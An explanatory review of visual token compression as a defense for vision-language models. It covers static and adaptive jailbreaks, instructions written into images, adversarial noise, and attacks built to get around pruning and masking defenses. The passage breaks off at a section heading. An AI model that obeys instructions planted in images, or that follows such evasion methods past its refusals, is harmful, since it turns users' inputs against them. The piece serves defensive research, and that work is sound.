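# Input Compression as a Defense Against Contextual Manipulation

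## How images become tokens, and how their content can steer a model

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images. An encoder turns each image into a sequence of vectors, called visual tokens, and the language model processes them together with the user's question. Contextual manipulation means steering such a model through content placed in its input, without changing its weights. An attacker can do this by adding faint noise to a photograph or writing a sentence across it. Token compression is any reduction in the number of visual tokens. Engineers developed it to save computation, and some researchers now propose it as a defense, reasoning that content can't influence the model if it is removed before reaching it.

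### From image to tokens

Much of the research on token compression uses LLaVA-1.5, an open model with a simple design. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes the model, which consists of an image encoder, a language model, and a small network called the projector that connects them.

The encoder is a version of CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. It cuts a 336×336-pixel image into patches of 14×14 pixels, 24 along each side and 576 in all, and outputs one vector for each patch. Each vector also contains information from other patches, because the encoder's layers mix information between them.

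The projector then converts these vectors to the format of the language model's word vectors. *X-LLaVA* (2024) reports that 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers go in and 576 vectors of 5,120 numbers come out. The projector was a single matrix in the original LLaVA, which *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced, and is a two-layer network in LLaVA-1.5. The projected vectors go into the sequence ahead of the user's text, as *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes. The language model then applies the same operations to vectors from patches as to vectors from words. An image can therefore be used to manipulate the model, because whatever the encoder extracts from it, including writing, enters the same sequence as the user's request.

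Larger images use more tokens, and doubling an image's width and height quadruples the count. Current commercial systems allow well over 576 tokens per image. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Vision*, Claude models use one visual token per block of 28×28 pixels, and the newer ones accept up to 4,784 tokens per image. OpenAI documents patches of 32×32 pixels and a limit of 30,000 patches per image. Google's *Media resolution* recommends a setting of at most 1,120 tokens for most image analysis with Gemini. Anthropic and OpenAI also shrink images that exceed certain limits. Shrinking introduces a weakness, because an attacker can prepare a picture whose content changes when a system scales it down.

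### Attention

A language model combines its tokens through attention. For each token *i* it computes a query vector $q_i$, a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$. It multiplies the query of token *i* with the key of every token *j* that token *i* has access to (in a language model, itself and the tokens before it) and turns the results into weights:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k})}$$

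Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key vector. This function, the softmax, makes all weights positive and makes them add up to 1. The output for token *i* is the weighted sum $\sum_j a_{ij} v_j$, so $a_{ij}$ is token *j*'s share of it. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced this form of attention and writes it for all tokens at once as softmax(QKᵀ/√d_k)V. A high weight means only that the query and key match well, and does not indicate whether the content of token *j* is true or whether an attacker put it there.

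Attention is also the reason for compressing the input. *An Image is Worth 1/2 Tokens After Layer 2* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) estimates the operations in one layer as $4nd^2 + 2n^2d + 2ndm$, where *n* is the number of tokens, *d* the length of their vectors and *m* the width of the layer's feed-forward part. Halving *n* halves the first and third terms and cuts the second to a quarter. Most of the possible reduction comes from compressing the image, because images and other non-text inputs make up over 80% of the sequence in most reasoning tasks, according to *A Survey of Token Compression for Efficient Multimodal Large Language Models* (Shao, Tao and colleagues, 2025).

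### Importance scores and top-K selection

A method that discards tokens needs a rule for choosing them. The usual rule gives each visual token *j* an importance score, the average attention it receives from a set *R* of reference tokens:

$$s_j = \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{i \in R} a_{ij}$$

It then keeps the *K* tokens with the highest scores, where *K* is the token budget. Methods differ mainly in what they put into *R*. FastV (Chen and colleagues) averages over all other tokens in the sequence. *Less Is More — Until It Breaks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the score over text tokens, so the ranking depends on the question. Methods that work on the encoder's output often use only the special token in which CLIP's encoder summarizes the whole image. These methods keep the same patches whatever the user asks.

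Suppose an encoder cuts a street photograph into six patches, in two rows of three, and the user asks what color the traffic light is. The reference tokens are the words "traffic" and "light".

| Token | Content of patch | Weight from "traffic" | Weight from "light" | Score | Kept at K = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sky | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 | no |
| 2 | traffic light | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.28 | yes |
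| 3 | building | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.04 | no |
| 4 | car | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.14 | yes |
| 5 | road sign | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 | yes |
| 6 | road | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 | no |

The weights in each column add up to less than 1 because the remaining weight falls on text tokens. With a budget of three, the model keeps tokens 2, 4 and 5 in their original order. An instruction painted on the building would disappear along with token 3, while the same instruction on the road sign would stay. The model keeps or drops each token whole, so if the building's score rose from 0.04 to 0.11, its token would replace the road sign's.

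### Kinds of compression and where they act

Token dropping, also called pruning, is the procedure in the table. Pooling or merging replaces several tokens with one average or combined token. In the street photograph, averaging each upper patch with the one below it would also leave three tokens, but one of them would blend the traffic light with the road sign. Simple pooling like this needs no scores, and Shao and colleagues note that it typically leaves 25% of the tokens, which would be 144 for LLaVA-1.5. Other methods merge similar tokens from anywhere in the image. Query-based compression summarizes the whole image in a few learned tokens. A trained module holds a fixed set of query vectors, and each one draws on all patches through attention. BLIP-2, an early example, passes on 32 tokens. Dropping and simple pooling can work on an already trained model, but the query module requires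 training.

Many methods combine these operations. *Still There, No Longer Seen* (2026) uses VisionZip with a budget of 64 tokens. In this configuration, VisionZip keeps 54 high-attention tokens and merges the rest into 10, so information from a low-ranked patch can survive in diluted form.

Methods also differ in where they act, as *Object-Centric Vision Token Pruning for Vision Language Models* (2025) describes. ToMe merges tokens inside the encoder. VisionZip works between the encoder and the language model, as do query-based modules. FastV drops tokens inside the language model, after its second layer. The location matters a good deal for a defense because it affects how much of a dropped token's content remains. If a method drops a token before the language model, only what the encoder has already mixed into other tokens can get through. If it drops the token after layer 2, the text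 tokens have had two layers to absorb its content. *Rethinking Visual Token Reduction in LVLMs under Cross-modal Misalignment* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counts this early mixing as an advantage, because useful visual cues may already be in the text tokens when pruning begins. Harmful content could survive in the same way.

The survey *Towards Efficient Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) credits FastV with introducing token pruning to these models. FastV was designed to reduce the computation they require, and Chen and colleagues report 45% fewer operations on the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 without a loss in performance. Researchers only later proposed compression as a defense. In *Visual Token Compression Enhances Robustness of MLLMs*, Gu, Cui and colleagues (2026) present their work as the first to show that pruning visual tokens makes such models more robust, including against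 jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to comply with requests it should refuse.

### Four kinds of manipulation

**Small pixel perturbations** change many pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. A common limit is that no color value may change by more than ε. With ε = 16/255, a value on the usual 0 to 255 scale can change by at most 16. Within that limit, the attacker searches for the change that best produces the desired error, often by pushing the encoder's output toward its output for a different image. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), a perturbed picture of a military tank leads the model to describe an ambulance.

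**Instructions written into an image.** *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (2025) gave models a picture of a tiger with text that told them not to describe the image, then asked what the picture showed. All the models tested could read the text, but only the larger ones, including GPT-4 and the 72-billion-parameter LLaVA, followed the instruction, so the more capable models were more vulnerable. A written label can also mislead a model without giving an instruction. *QuISE* (2026) traces such attacks to work from 2021 in which CLIP classified images by a wrong written label instead of the object shown.

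**Harmful requests rendered as images.** Here the user is the attacker, whereas a hidden instruction usually targets a user who doesn't know about it. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) rendered attack prompts as black text on a white background and sent them with the neutral line "Follow the instructions in the image". A safety filter that checks only typed text would miss the prompt. The image contains only the prompt, so a compression method cannot remove the prompt and leave a useful image.

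**Suggestive but legitimate scenes and colors.** In *Visual Persuasion* (2026), Cherep and colleagues used an image generator to alter the lighting, background or composition of photographs while keeping the product, house, hotel or job candidate recognizably the same. The edits shifted the choices of nine leading models and of human participants. *The Effects of Visual Priming on Cooperative Behavior in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested whether pictures of kindness or aggression, and red or green reward tables, affected how models played a cooperation game.

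Pixel noise contributes nothing to an image's meaning, so a perfect filter could remove it without losing anything a viewer would miss. Flattering light on a hotel room is part of what the photograph shows, so a filter that removed it would remove some of the scene. Written text can be an intrusion, such as a planted instruction, or content the user may need the model to read, such as the text of an invoice or a street sign.

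### Attackers and measurements

How well a defense performs depends on what its designers assume about the attacker. A white-box attacker knows the system's weights and can compute exactly how each pixel affects the output. A black-box attacker lacks that access and must query the system or prepare the attack on a substitute model and hope that it transfers. In the black-box setting of *Less Is More — Until It Breaks*, the attacker knows neither the target model nor its compression settings. A gray-box attacker has partial access. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models under Visual Token Compression* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assumes full access to the image encoder, because developers often publish encoders, but no access to the compression module, its budget or the language model.

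Attacks also differ in whether the attacker plans for the defense. In a static attack, the attacker designs an image without considering the defense, then uses it unchanged against the defended system. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs the image for the whole system, including the defense. Against token dropping, a static attacker might spread a perturbation over all 576 tokens, most of which the system will discard, while an adaptive attacker would concentrate it on the tokens likely to survive. An adaptive attacker can work with incomplete knowledge, since a gray-box attacker who is unsure of the token budget can still optimize for a range of plausible budgets.

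Attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the behavior the attacker wants. Clean accuracy is the share of correct answers on unaltered inputs, and robust accuracy is the same share on attacked inputs. A wrong answer on an attacked input lowers robust accuracy but doesn't always count as a successful attack. For example, a model that calls the tank a tractor is wrong, but the attacker wanted it to answer "ambulance". Some jailbreak studies, including one by Gu and colleagues, instead report how often the model refuses, in which case a higher figure is better.

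Clean and robust accuracy should be reported together, because a smaller gap between them can come mostly from lower clean accuracy. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly on clean images and 50 under attack, and compression changes these figures to 60 and 55. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 5, but only 5 points of that reduction come from higher accuracy under attack. The other 20 come from lower accuracy on clean images.

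### Three views of compression as a defense

Researchers who favor compression argue that manipulation works largely through visual tokens a model doesn't need, so removing the right ones weakens the attack and keeps the useful content. Sceptics compare compression to input purification, an older practice that transforms an input to remove an attack before the model reads it. Several purification defenses looked strong against static attacks but failed against adaptive ones, and sceptics expect compression to fail against them too. A middle view is that removing tokens protects a model only when it comes with a certificate, a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the model's answer on a given input.

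## The case that removing visual tokens protects a model

### Why an image can weaken refusals

Developers mainly use text to train language models to refuse harmful requests. When they attach an image encoder, the model receives vectors that this safety training covered little or not at all. If the resulting weakness comes from those vectors, removing the responsible ones should undo it.

In *Q-MLLM*, Zhao, Li and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5 to describe pictures of pornography, blood, weapons and similar subjects. The model avoided a toxic response in 1.0% of cases. That figure overstates the problem, since the image collections also include alcohol, cigarettes and knives, which a model has little reason not to describe. In *Dynamic Token Reweighting for Robust Vision-Language Models*, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2025) paired jailbreak prompts with a blank image, and LLaVA-1.5 gave a harmful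 answer 47.3% of the time. They don't give a rate for the same prompts without an image, so it is unclear how much of the 47.3% the image caused.

Jiang and colleagues explain the weakness with the refusal direction, which is the difference between a model's average internal vector for harmful typed requests and its average for harmless ones. Adding an image shifts the vector for a harmful request along this direction toward the harmless average, and the model answers a request it would otherwise have refused.

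This explanation is the main support for removal because it means a defender doesn't have to identify the attack. A filter that looks for noise or hidden writing has to recognize each kind of attack, while a defense based on the shift only has to find the tokens that move the model away from the state in which its safety training works, whatever the attacker put into them. The defense depends on finding those particular tokens, since removing every visual token would make the system behave like the text model again but leave it unable to use the image.

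### Removing the tokens furthest from the text

Gu and colleagues look for the responsible tokens among those the text uses least. They hypothesize that training never aligns images and language perfectly, so some visual tokens don't resemble anything the language model learned to handle. They call these tokens out-of-distribution and their method out-of-distribution visual token pruning (OOD-VTP).

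The method lets the model process the image and the question together up to some layer *k*. There it measures how far each visual token *j* is from the text:

$$D_j = \min_{i \in S} \left(-\bar{a}_{ij}\right)$$

Here *S* is the second half of the text tokens, and $\bar{a}_{ij}$ is the attention weight from text token *i* to visual token *j*, averaged over the layer's attention heads (parallel copies of the attention computation). Because of the minus sign, a visual token is close if at least one text token in *S* gives it a high weight, and distant if none does. The method discards the r% of visual tokens with the largest distances, and the remaining layers run without them. It uses only the second half of the text because later tokens contain more information about the image and the question.

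This distance is an importance score with its sign reversed. In the street photograph, the traffic light, the car and the road sign get the highest weights from the question, so OOD-VTP would keep the same three tokens as the averaging rule. OOD-VTP differs from FastV mostly in that it prunes later, at a layer that Gu and colleagues choose by experiment.

They ran these experiments on two open 7-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision, and three benchmarks that use images to deliver harmful requests. SafeBench has 500 pictures of harmful text on a white background. MM-SafetyBench has 5,040 image-question pairs, with the harmful part of each request in the image as a generated picture or writing. HADES has 750 pairs and combines writing, a generated picture and an adversarial image. In all three benchmarks, the user is the attacker and the attacks are static.

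The researchers set aside 30% of each benchmark's examples for choosing a pruning setting. On Qwen2.5-VL, they used these examples to try pruning 25%, 50% and 75% of the visual tokens at each of the 28 layers, then ran the best of these 84 settings on the other 70%. The best layer was 13 for SafeBench, 11 for MM-SafetyBench and 2 for HADES. On LLaVA-OneVision, the best layers for the three benchmarks were 3 to 5. Middle layers, which the paper emphasizes, were best for only two of these six combinations of model and benchmark.

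The refusal rate is the share of responses that contain phrases such as "I am sorry". A second metric, the harmless output rate (HOR), uses GPT-5 mini to score each response from 1, a refusal, to 5, full compliance. A response gets 0 if the model misunderstood the request because compression had removed essential parts of it. HOR is the share of responses that score exactly 1, so a harmless but irrelevant answer doesn't count. On 100 responses that people also rated, HOR agreed with the human ratings 96% of the time, and the refusal rate agreed with them 89% of the time.

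| Method | Qwen2.5-VL, refusals | Qwen2.5-VL, HOR | LLaVA-OneVision, refusals | LLaVA-OneVision, HOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 20.38% | 39.97% | 15.47% | 26.13% |
| FastV | 22.68% | 39.83% | 16.75% | 27.45% |
| Average pooling | 19.76% | 39.27% | 21.30% | 31.89% |
| OOD-VTP | 33.67% | 50.09% | 24.43% | 32.76% |

On average across the three benchmarks, OOD-VTP raised refusals by about 13 percentage points on Qwen2.5-VL and by 9 on LLaVA-OneVision. Even with the defense, Qwen2.5-VL on average failed to refuse half the requests by the judge's count and two-thirds by the keyword count.

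On LLaVA-OneVision, much of the benefit may come from a coarser image rather than from the removal of particular tokens. Average pooling, which replaces groups of tokens with their average and can't single out misaligned ones, achieved about two-thirds of OOD-VTP's gain in refusals and most of its gain in HOR on that model. It didn't help on Qwen2.5-VL.

FastV had opposite effects on two benchmarks, which its averages obscure. On Qwen2.5-VL, it lowered the refusal rate on SafeBench from 19% to 0% but raised it on HADES from 8.49% to 29.81%, nearly matching OOD-VTP's 30%. When Gu and colleagues moved FastV's pruning to layers 13 to 17, its refusal rate on SafeBench rose to 29.50%, compared with 32.50% for OOD-VTP in the same test. Most of OOD-VTP's advantage on SafeBench therefore came from pruning at later layers, and only 3 points came from its new distance measure.

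One possible reason is that by layer 13 the text tokens already contain the meaning of the request written in the image. Pruning there removes the picture of the words but leaves their meaning in text tokens, the kind of token the model's safety training dealt with. Pruning after layer 2 may remove the request before its meaning has reached the text tokens. This fits Gu and colleagues' account of how visual information moves into the text tokens, but it doesn't explain why layer 2 was best for HADES.

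When they pruned the closest tokens instead of the most distant ones, robustness fell sharply, and random pruning gave results in between. This shows that reducing the number of tokens is not enough by itself to protect a model. It is weaker evidence that the distant tokens cause the harm, because a model that loses the closest tokens may no longer understand the request, and both metrics count a misunderstood request as a failure to refuse.

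A system doesn't need a separate search for the best pruning setting on every benchmark. With pruning fixed at layer 14, Qwen2.5-VL refused 30.50% of SafeBench requests, close to the 31.50% at the best setting. On MM-SafetyBench, however, using the fixed layer reduced the gain over the undefended model from 5.85 points to 1.93.

OOD-VTP looks more useful as an addition to other defenses than as a replacement for them. AdaShield, for example, adds a prompt telling the model to check whether the image is safe. On SafeBench, Qwen2.5-VL refused 72% of requests with AdaShield alone and 93.8% with both defenses. SafeBench contains only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. On MME, a benchmark of general ability, the model scored 2,295 with no defense, 2,302 with OOD-VTP, 2,242 with AdaShield and 2,200 with both.

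Pruning hurt reading more than general ability. On OCRBench, which has 1,000 questions about text in images, the score fell from 861 to 753 when OOD-VTP removed 75% of the tokens. Removing 25% left the score at 855 and still raised refusals on SafeBench from 19% to 25.5%, about half the gain from removing 75%.

Gu and colleagues also tested images with adversarial noise. On images optimized on the older Qwen2-VL with a noise limit of 32/255, refusals rose from 91.35% to 98.08%, so the undefended model already refused most of the time. Against FORCE, another attack that transfers from other models, attack success fell from 11% to zero on one set of requests and from 2.69% to zero on a second. FastV did equally well against FORCE. Either kind of pruning may simply disrupt noise fitted to a different model.

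### Masking the tokens with the most influence

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Localize and Neutralize*, remove tokens for nearly the opposite reason. They study images with noise or an adversarial patch that make a model produce text of the attacker's choosing, such as a link to a malicious website. In one experiment, they replaced a short run of neighboring visual tokens from such an image with zeros, measured how often the attack still worked, and repeated this along the whole sequence. The attack worked as before at most positions, but its success rate dropped sharply at a few narrow stretches. This showed that the attack depended on a small number of tokens, even though the noise covered the whole picture.

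Their defense, gradient token masking (GTM), tries to find those tokens while the model is running. Let $e_j$ be a visual token and $h_1$ the vector in the last layer from which the model predicts the first token of its answer. Each visual token gets the score

$$s_j = \left\lVert \nabla_{e_j} \lVert h_1 \rVert_2 \right\rVert_2$$

which measures how much the length of $h_1$ changes when $e_j$ changes slightly. GTM sets the 5% of visual tokens with the highest scores to zero, about 29 of the 576 in LLaVA-1.5, and the model answers from the rest.

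Ideally, a defender would measure how much each token contributes to the attacker's target text, but the defender doesn't know that text. The defender could use the probability of the answer's first token instead, but this fails when the target text begins the way a normal answer would, for example with "I", because the gradient then contains almost no information about the words that follow.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, their score ranks the tokens in the same order as the attacker's loss would. Apart from small terms, the gradient of that loss for token *j* is $g^\top \nabla_{e_j} h_1$, where *g* is how the loss on the rest of the target text changes with $h_1$. The score $s_j$ is the length of $h_1^\top \nabla_{e_j} h_1$ divided by the length of $h_1$. The two orders agree if *g* and $h_1$ point in the same direction, and the proof assumes they roughly do.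 The theorem supports the choice of score but doesn't guarantee that masking will stop an attack. When the attacker's text began like a normal answer, 24.55% of attacks still succeeded with GTM, compared with 30.91% when masking relied on the first token's probability.

GTM gives strong results against static attacks. VMA, a perturbation attack used for goals such as extracting private information or making the model refuse ordinary questions, succeeded in 90.54% of attempts on Qwen2-VL, 99.09% on Phi-3-Vision and 99.64% on LLaVA-1.5. GTM reduced these rates to zero, 1.64% and 1.27%. With GTM, another perturbation attack, ImgHijack, succeeded at most 5.45% of the time when it used noise across the image. When it used one kind of moving patch, GTM reduced its success rate from 48.18% to 13.64%.

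GTM was less effective when the attacker manipulated the typed prompt as well as the image. It reduced the success rate of one such attack, UMK, from 98.18% to 24.55%, and that of another, BAP, from 30.91% to 20.91%. Some of the manipulation in these attacks is in the text, which masking visual tokens doesn't change.

In the appendix, Qwen2-VL's score on MM-Vet, a benchmark of general visual abilities, falls from 62.3 to 56.8, although the main text describes "virtually no performance degradation" on that benchmark. Accuracy on HR-Bench-4K, which asks about very small objects in large pictures, falls from 67.62% to 61.75%. The defense adds little computation, raising the average response time from 3.28 to 3.50 seconds.

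GTM and OOD-VTP make different assumptions about which tokens are dangerous. OOD-VTP keeps the tokens that draw the most attention from the text, while GTM removes the tokens with the most influence on the answer. They also address different attacks. OOD-VTP's main tests use readable writing and generated pictures, while GTM is intended only for adversarial noise and patches. Good results for both therefore don't show that one identifiable group of tokens is responsible for manipulation in general. A system that faced both kinds of attack might need both defenses, and would lose some accuracy to each.

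### Moving the model back toward refusal

Jiang and colleagues use the refusal direction itself as the criterion for weighting visual tokens. Their method, dynamic token reweighting (DTR), gives every visual token a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights separately for each request. They first estimate the refusal direction, once for each model, from 32 harmful and 32 harmless typed prompts. They subtract the average internal vector for the harmful prompts from the average for the harmless ones and call the difference *d*.

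For a request *x*, let *f(x)* be the internal vector at the last token, and let *x(α)* be the same request with each visual token multiplied by its weight in *α*. DTR looks for the weights that minimize

$$\mathcal{L}(\alpha) = \frac{f(x(\alpha)) \cdot d}{\lVert d \rVert} + \lambda \left\lVert f(x) - f(x(\alpha)) \right\rVert_2$$

Lowering the first term moves the request further toward the harmful side, where the model tends to refuse. The second term penalizes changes to the model's internal state, and λ, which Jiang and colleagues set to 0.1, balances the two terms. All weights start at 1 and change over four gradient steps. DTR can then drop the tokens with the lowest weights, and they found that dropping 20% gave a good balance between speed and ability.

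Jiang and colleagues expect reweighting to move disguised harmful requests toward refusal without making a model refuse harmless ones as well. They reason that the disguise moves a harmful request away from refusal, so reweighting can move it a long way back, while a harmless request has no such shift to undo. When they compared 100 requests from HADES with 100 ordinary ones from MM-Vet, the HADES requests moved much further.

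The tests of DTR used HADES, MM-SafetyBench and JailbreakV-28K, all static attacks. Against the strongest version of HADES, which combines a generated picture, writing and an adversarial perturbation, DTR reduced attack success from 80.8% to 9.1% on LLaVA-1.5 with the language model Vicuna, and from 56.9% to 15.9% on a version of LLaVA with Llama 2. AdaShield came close in the same tests, with 10.3% and 17.6%.

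DTR's clearer advantage is how much of the model's ability it preserves. On MM-Vet, the Llama 2 version scored 50.3 for recognizing objects both with and without DTR, but only 36.2 with AdaShield. DTR did lower the mathematics score from 29.2 to 23.8 and the reading score from 33.4 to 30.6, and it raised average response time from 3.65 to 4.01 seconds.

The paper's supplement examines whether individual weights are needed or whether weakening the whole image uniformly is enough. In its example, a man and a dog are in a burning building and the user asks what the image shows. At a uniform weight of 0.3, the model described a man with a remote control in a cozy room with a fireplace. At 0.5, it described the man with a fire extinguisher that isn't in the picture. The supplement counts this as an error, yet it counts the response with DTR as accurate even though that response includes the same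 extinguisher. The example shows that strong uniform weakening ruins the description, but it doesn't establish that individual weights prevent invented details.

### Limiting what each token can carry

Q-MLLM keeps all the visual tokens but restricts what each can contain. In LLaVA-1.5, a visual token is a list of thousands of numbers that can vary freely, so an attacker can change it in tiny steps in whatever direction helps. Zhao and colleagues replace each patch's vector with the nearest entry in a codebook, a learned list of 16,000 vectors. This step, called vector quantization, discards any small change that leaves the nearest entry the same.

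This method severely compresses the information in the tokens rather than reducing their number, which remains 576. Choosing one of 16,000 entries takes about 14 bits per token, so the language model receives roughly one kilobyte about the whole image. The restriction requires training. Zhao and colleagues first train the projector and codebooks on about 558,000 image-text pairs, then adapt the language model with 665,000 conversations.

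A second codebook, with only 128 entries, serves as a filter. The researchers first sort example pictures into these entries, for example 50 from each harmful category and 500 neutral ones. The system then matches the encoder's summary of each new image to an entry, and rejects the image if a single harmful category makes up more than 60% of the examples there. On the collections of toxic images, Q-MLLM defended against 75.9%, and it wrongly flagged 3.6% of neutral images. This part of its protection comes from recognizing harmful pictures and doesn't involve the codebook for patches.

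For jailbreaks, Zhao and colleagues assume a white-box attacker. Two of their attacks, ImgJP and VAA, use gradients to search for adversarial noise. The other two, FigStep and MM-SafetyBench, put harmful content into the image as writing or generated pictures and aren't tailored to the model. On average, LLaVA-1.5 withstood 49.5% of attacks and Q-MLLM withstood 98.4%. Q-MLLM withstood every ImgJP attack, even with no limit on the noise. InstructBLIP, which also uses query-based compression but lacks Q-MLLM's codebooks, withstood 51.9%, hardly more than LLaVA-1.5.

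Part of the difference may come from the language models. The paper lists Llama 2 for this version of Q-MLLM and Vicuna for LLaVA-1.5, and Jiang and colleagues describe LLaVA with Vicuna as less aligned than LLaVA with Llama 2. The effect on ability was mixed. Q-MLLM scored 66.2% on ScienceQA, a set of science questions, compared with 61.2% for LLaVA-1.5. On POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that aren't in the image, it scored 78.9%, compared with 83.3% for LLaVA-1.5.

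Zhao and colleagues attribute the perfect result against ImgJP to the codebook, which blocks the gradient that an attacker would follow. Their own training procedure gets around this by passing an approximate gradient through the codebook step, and an attacker with full access could do the same. That attack would be a harder test than one whose gradient stops at the codebook, because it would measure how much the restriction itself protects the model once the attacker has a way to search.

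*SecurityLingua* (2025) applies a related idea to text. Jailbreak prompts often wrap a harmful request in other material so that it no longer resembles what the model was trained to refuse. SecurityLingua uses a trained compressor to reduce the prompt to the words that reveal the user's intention. It adds this short version to the system prompt, and the model still receives the full original. Like DTR, it tries to return a disguised request to a form that existing safety training can handle. It defends against users who type jailbreaks, so it gives some support to the general idea but no evidence about visual tokens.

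### Attackers who know the defense

The papers on OOD-VTP, GTM and DTR all report adaptive attacks as well as static ones, though the adaptive attacks are mostly in appendices or supplements. Critics' frequent objection that such defenses were tested only on static attacks is therefore wrong for these three.

Gu and colleagues gave an attacker full knowledge of OOD-VTP's pruning rule. The attacker adjusted the image's pixels in up to 1,500 steps to try to make Qwen2.5-VL, with pruning active, begin its answer with "Sure, here is". A separate model then judged whether the answer was harmful. Gu and colleagues also tested CAGE, the gray-box attack on compressed models by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, which isn't specific to OOD-VTP. Under CAGE, refusals on SafeBench changed little, at 29.80% compared with 27.60% on clean images. But accuracy on GQA, a set of ordinary questions about photographs,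 fell from 60.53% to 39.70% with OOD-VTP and from 60.27% to 39.16% without it, so pruning gave almost no protection against wrong answers.

Zhang and colleagues tested three attacks designed to get around GTM. The first added a penalty for high scores on the tokens GTM would mask, which pushes the attacker to spread the manipulation over more of the image. The second applied GTM's mask at every step of the search, so the noise had to work through the remaining tokens. The third replaced the mask with a smooth approximation that an attacker can differentiate, but the search made no meaningful progress in 10,000 steps. The approximation may have been poor, so this failure doesn't necessarily show that the defense is strong.

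Jiang and colleagues' first test was less direct. They ranked the tokens by their DTR weights and set either the highest or the lowest 20% or 50% to zero. Removing the low-weight tokens made the model refuse more often. When the high-weight tokens were removed, the model tended to give harmless answers because it had lost the content of the request. No attacker searched for a better image in this test, but in the paper's supplement an attacker added noise to HADES images to reduce how far DTR could move a request back toward refusal.

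| Defense | Limit on noise | Attack success without defense | With defense, static attack | With defense, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OOD-VTP | 16/255 | 58% | 4% | 12% |
| OOD-VTP | 64/255 | 66% | 10% | 18% |
| OOD-VTP | none | 66% | 14% | 32% |
| GTM | 32/256 | 82.73% | 0.91% | 19.09% |
| GTM | 64/256 | 68.18% | 0% | 31.82% |
| DTR | 16/255 | 32% | 12% | 18% |

For GTM, the last column shows the more successful of the two attacks that worked. The DTR test used only 50 examples, so the increase from 12% to 18% is three more successes. The same adaptive images succeeded 68% of the time against the undefended model, far more often than the original images. As described, this attack aimed only to reduce the distance. An attacker who also searched for images that still produce a harmful answer after reweighting might do better.

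These results give proponents a good reply. Even an attacker who knew how the defense worked succeeded less than half as often as against an undefended model, though for DTR this holds only if the comparison uses the same adaptive images. Jiang and colleagues also give a reason why some protection should last. To get past the model's safety training, an attacker must move a harmful request away from refusal, but the further it moves, the more room DTR has to move it back. If the attacker keeps the shift small, the model is more likely to refuse in the first place. An attacker facing GTM has a similar problem, because concentrating the manipulation in a few tokens exposes it to the mask, and spreading it out means giving up the way such attacks normally work.

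The reply shows that planning for the defense doesn't immediately restore an attack to full strength, but not how much protection would remain against a better attack, because each success rate applies only to the attack the researchers tried. In the GTM tests at a limit of 32/256, the attack that penalized high scores succeeded 4.55% of the time, while the attack with the mask in the loop succeeded 19.09% of the time with the same 1,000 steps. If Zhang and colleagues had tried only the first, GTM would have looked about four times as robust.

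## The sceptics' case from earlier input-purification defenses

In the GTM tests, one adaptive attack succeeded about four times as often as another. Sceptics recognise this pattern from input-purification defenses, which date back to 2016. Several of the early ones were forms of compression, and most lost much or all of their measured protection once other researchers designed attacks specifically against them. Nearly all of this evidence comes from networks that classify photographs and attacks that add faint noise, so it applies to vision-language models only by analogy.

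### Input transformations, 2016 to 2018

JPEG compression saves space by discarding fine detail that people hardly notice, and adversarial noise is largely detail of that kind. *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy, 2016) gave a further reason to expect compression to help. Most classifiers are trained on JPEG files, so adversarial noise probably pushes a picture outside the range of training images, and compressing it again might bring it back. The researchers added adversarial noise to photographs, saved the results as JPEGs and gave them to a classifier that was right on 58% of clean images.

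| Largest change to a color value | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy after JPEG |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 23% | 48% |
| 5/255 | 11% | 26% |
| 10/255 | 9% | 17% |

JPEG reversed most of the damage from the faintest noise but little from stronger noise, which was still barely visible. JPEG did more than disturb the noise, since accuracy at the lowest noise level fell to 7% when the researchers made the same pixel changes in shuffled positions. They called JPEG "far from a solution", even though their attack was static and took only a single step.

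In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) argued that an image has far more room for variation than a classifier needs and that attackers use the surplus, a rationale that closely resembles the one for token compression. Their method reduces the number of color levels, which removes small changes to many pixels, and replaces each pixel with the median of its neighborhood, which removes large changes to a few. It then runs the classifier on the original and squeezed versions and rejects the image if the predictions differ too much. Against eleven static attacks, it detected 98% of adversarial images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and 85% in two collections of photographs (CIFAR-10 and ImageNet), with false alarms on about 5% of ordinary images. They left a thorough test against adaptive attackers to future work.

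Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, compared five transformations on ImageNet:

- Cropping and rescaling shifts the noise to positions for which the attacker did not design it.
- Bit-depth reduction leaves eight levels for each color.
- JPEG removes fine detail.
- Total-variation minimization keeps a random half of the pixels and computes the smoothest image that fits them, which removes isolated variations.
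- Image quilting rebuilds the picture from small patches of clean photographs, choosing for each spot a patch that resembles the original, so that none of the attacker's pixels remain.

Quilting does to pixels roughly what Q-MLLM's codebook does to patch vectors.

An ordinary classifier correctly labeled 40% to 60% of attacked images when its predictions were averaged over random crops, and 30% to 40% when the images were processed with total-variation minimization or quilting. Training the classifier on transformed images improved the results considerably. The best defense stopped 60% of gray-box attacks and 90% of black-box attacks. In these gray-box tests, the attacker knew the classifier but not the transformation, so the attacks were not adapted to the defense. Guo and colleagues thought their two best methods worked well because both are random and hard to differentiate through, which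 they expected to hinder even an attacker who knew about them.

### Why the defenses looked strong

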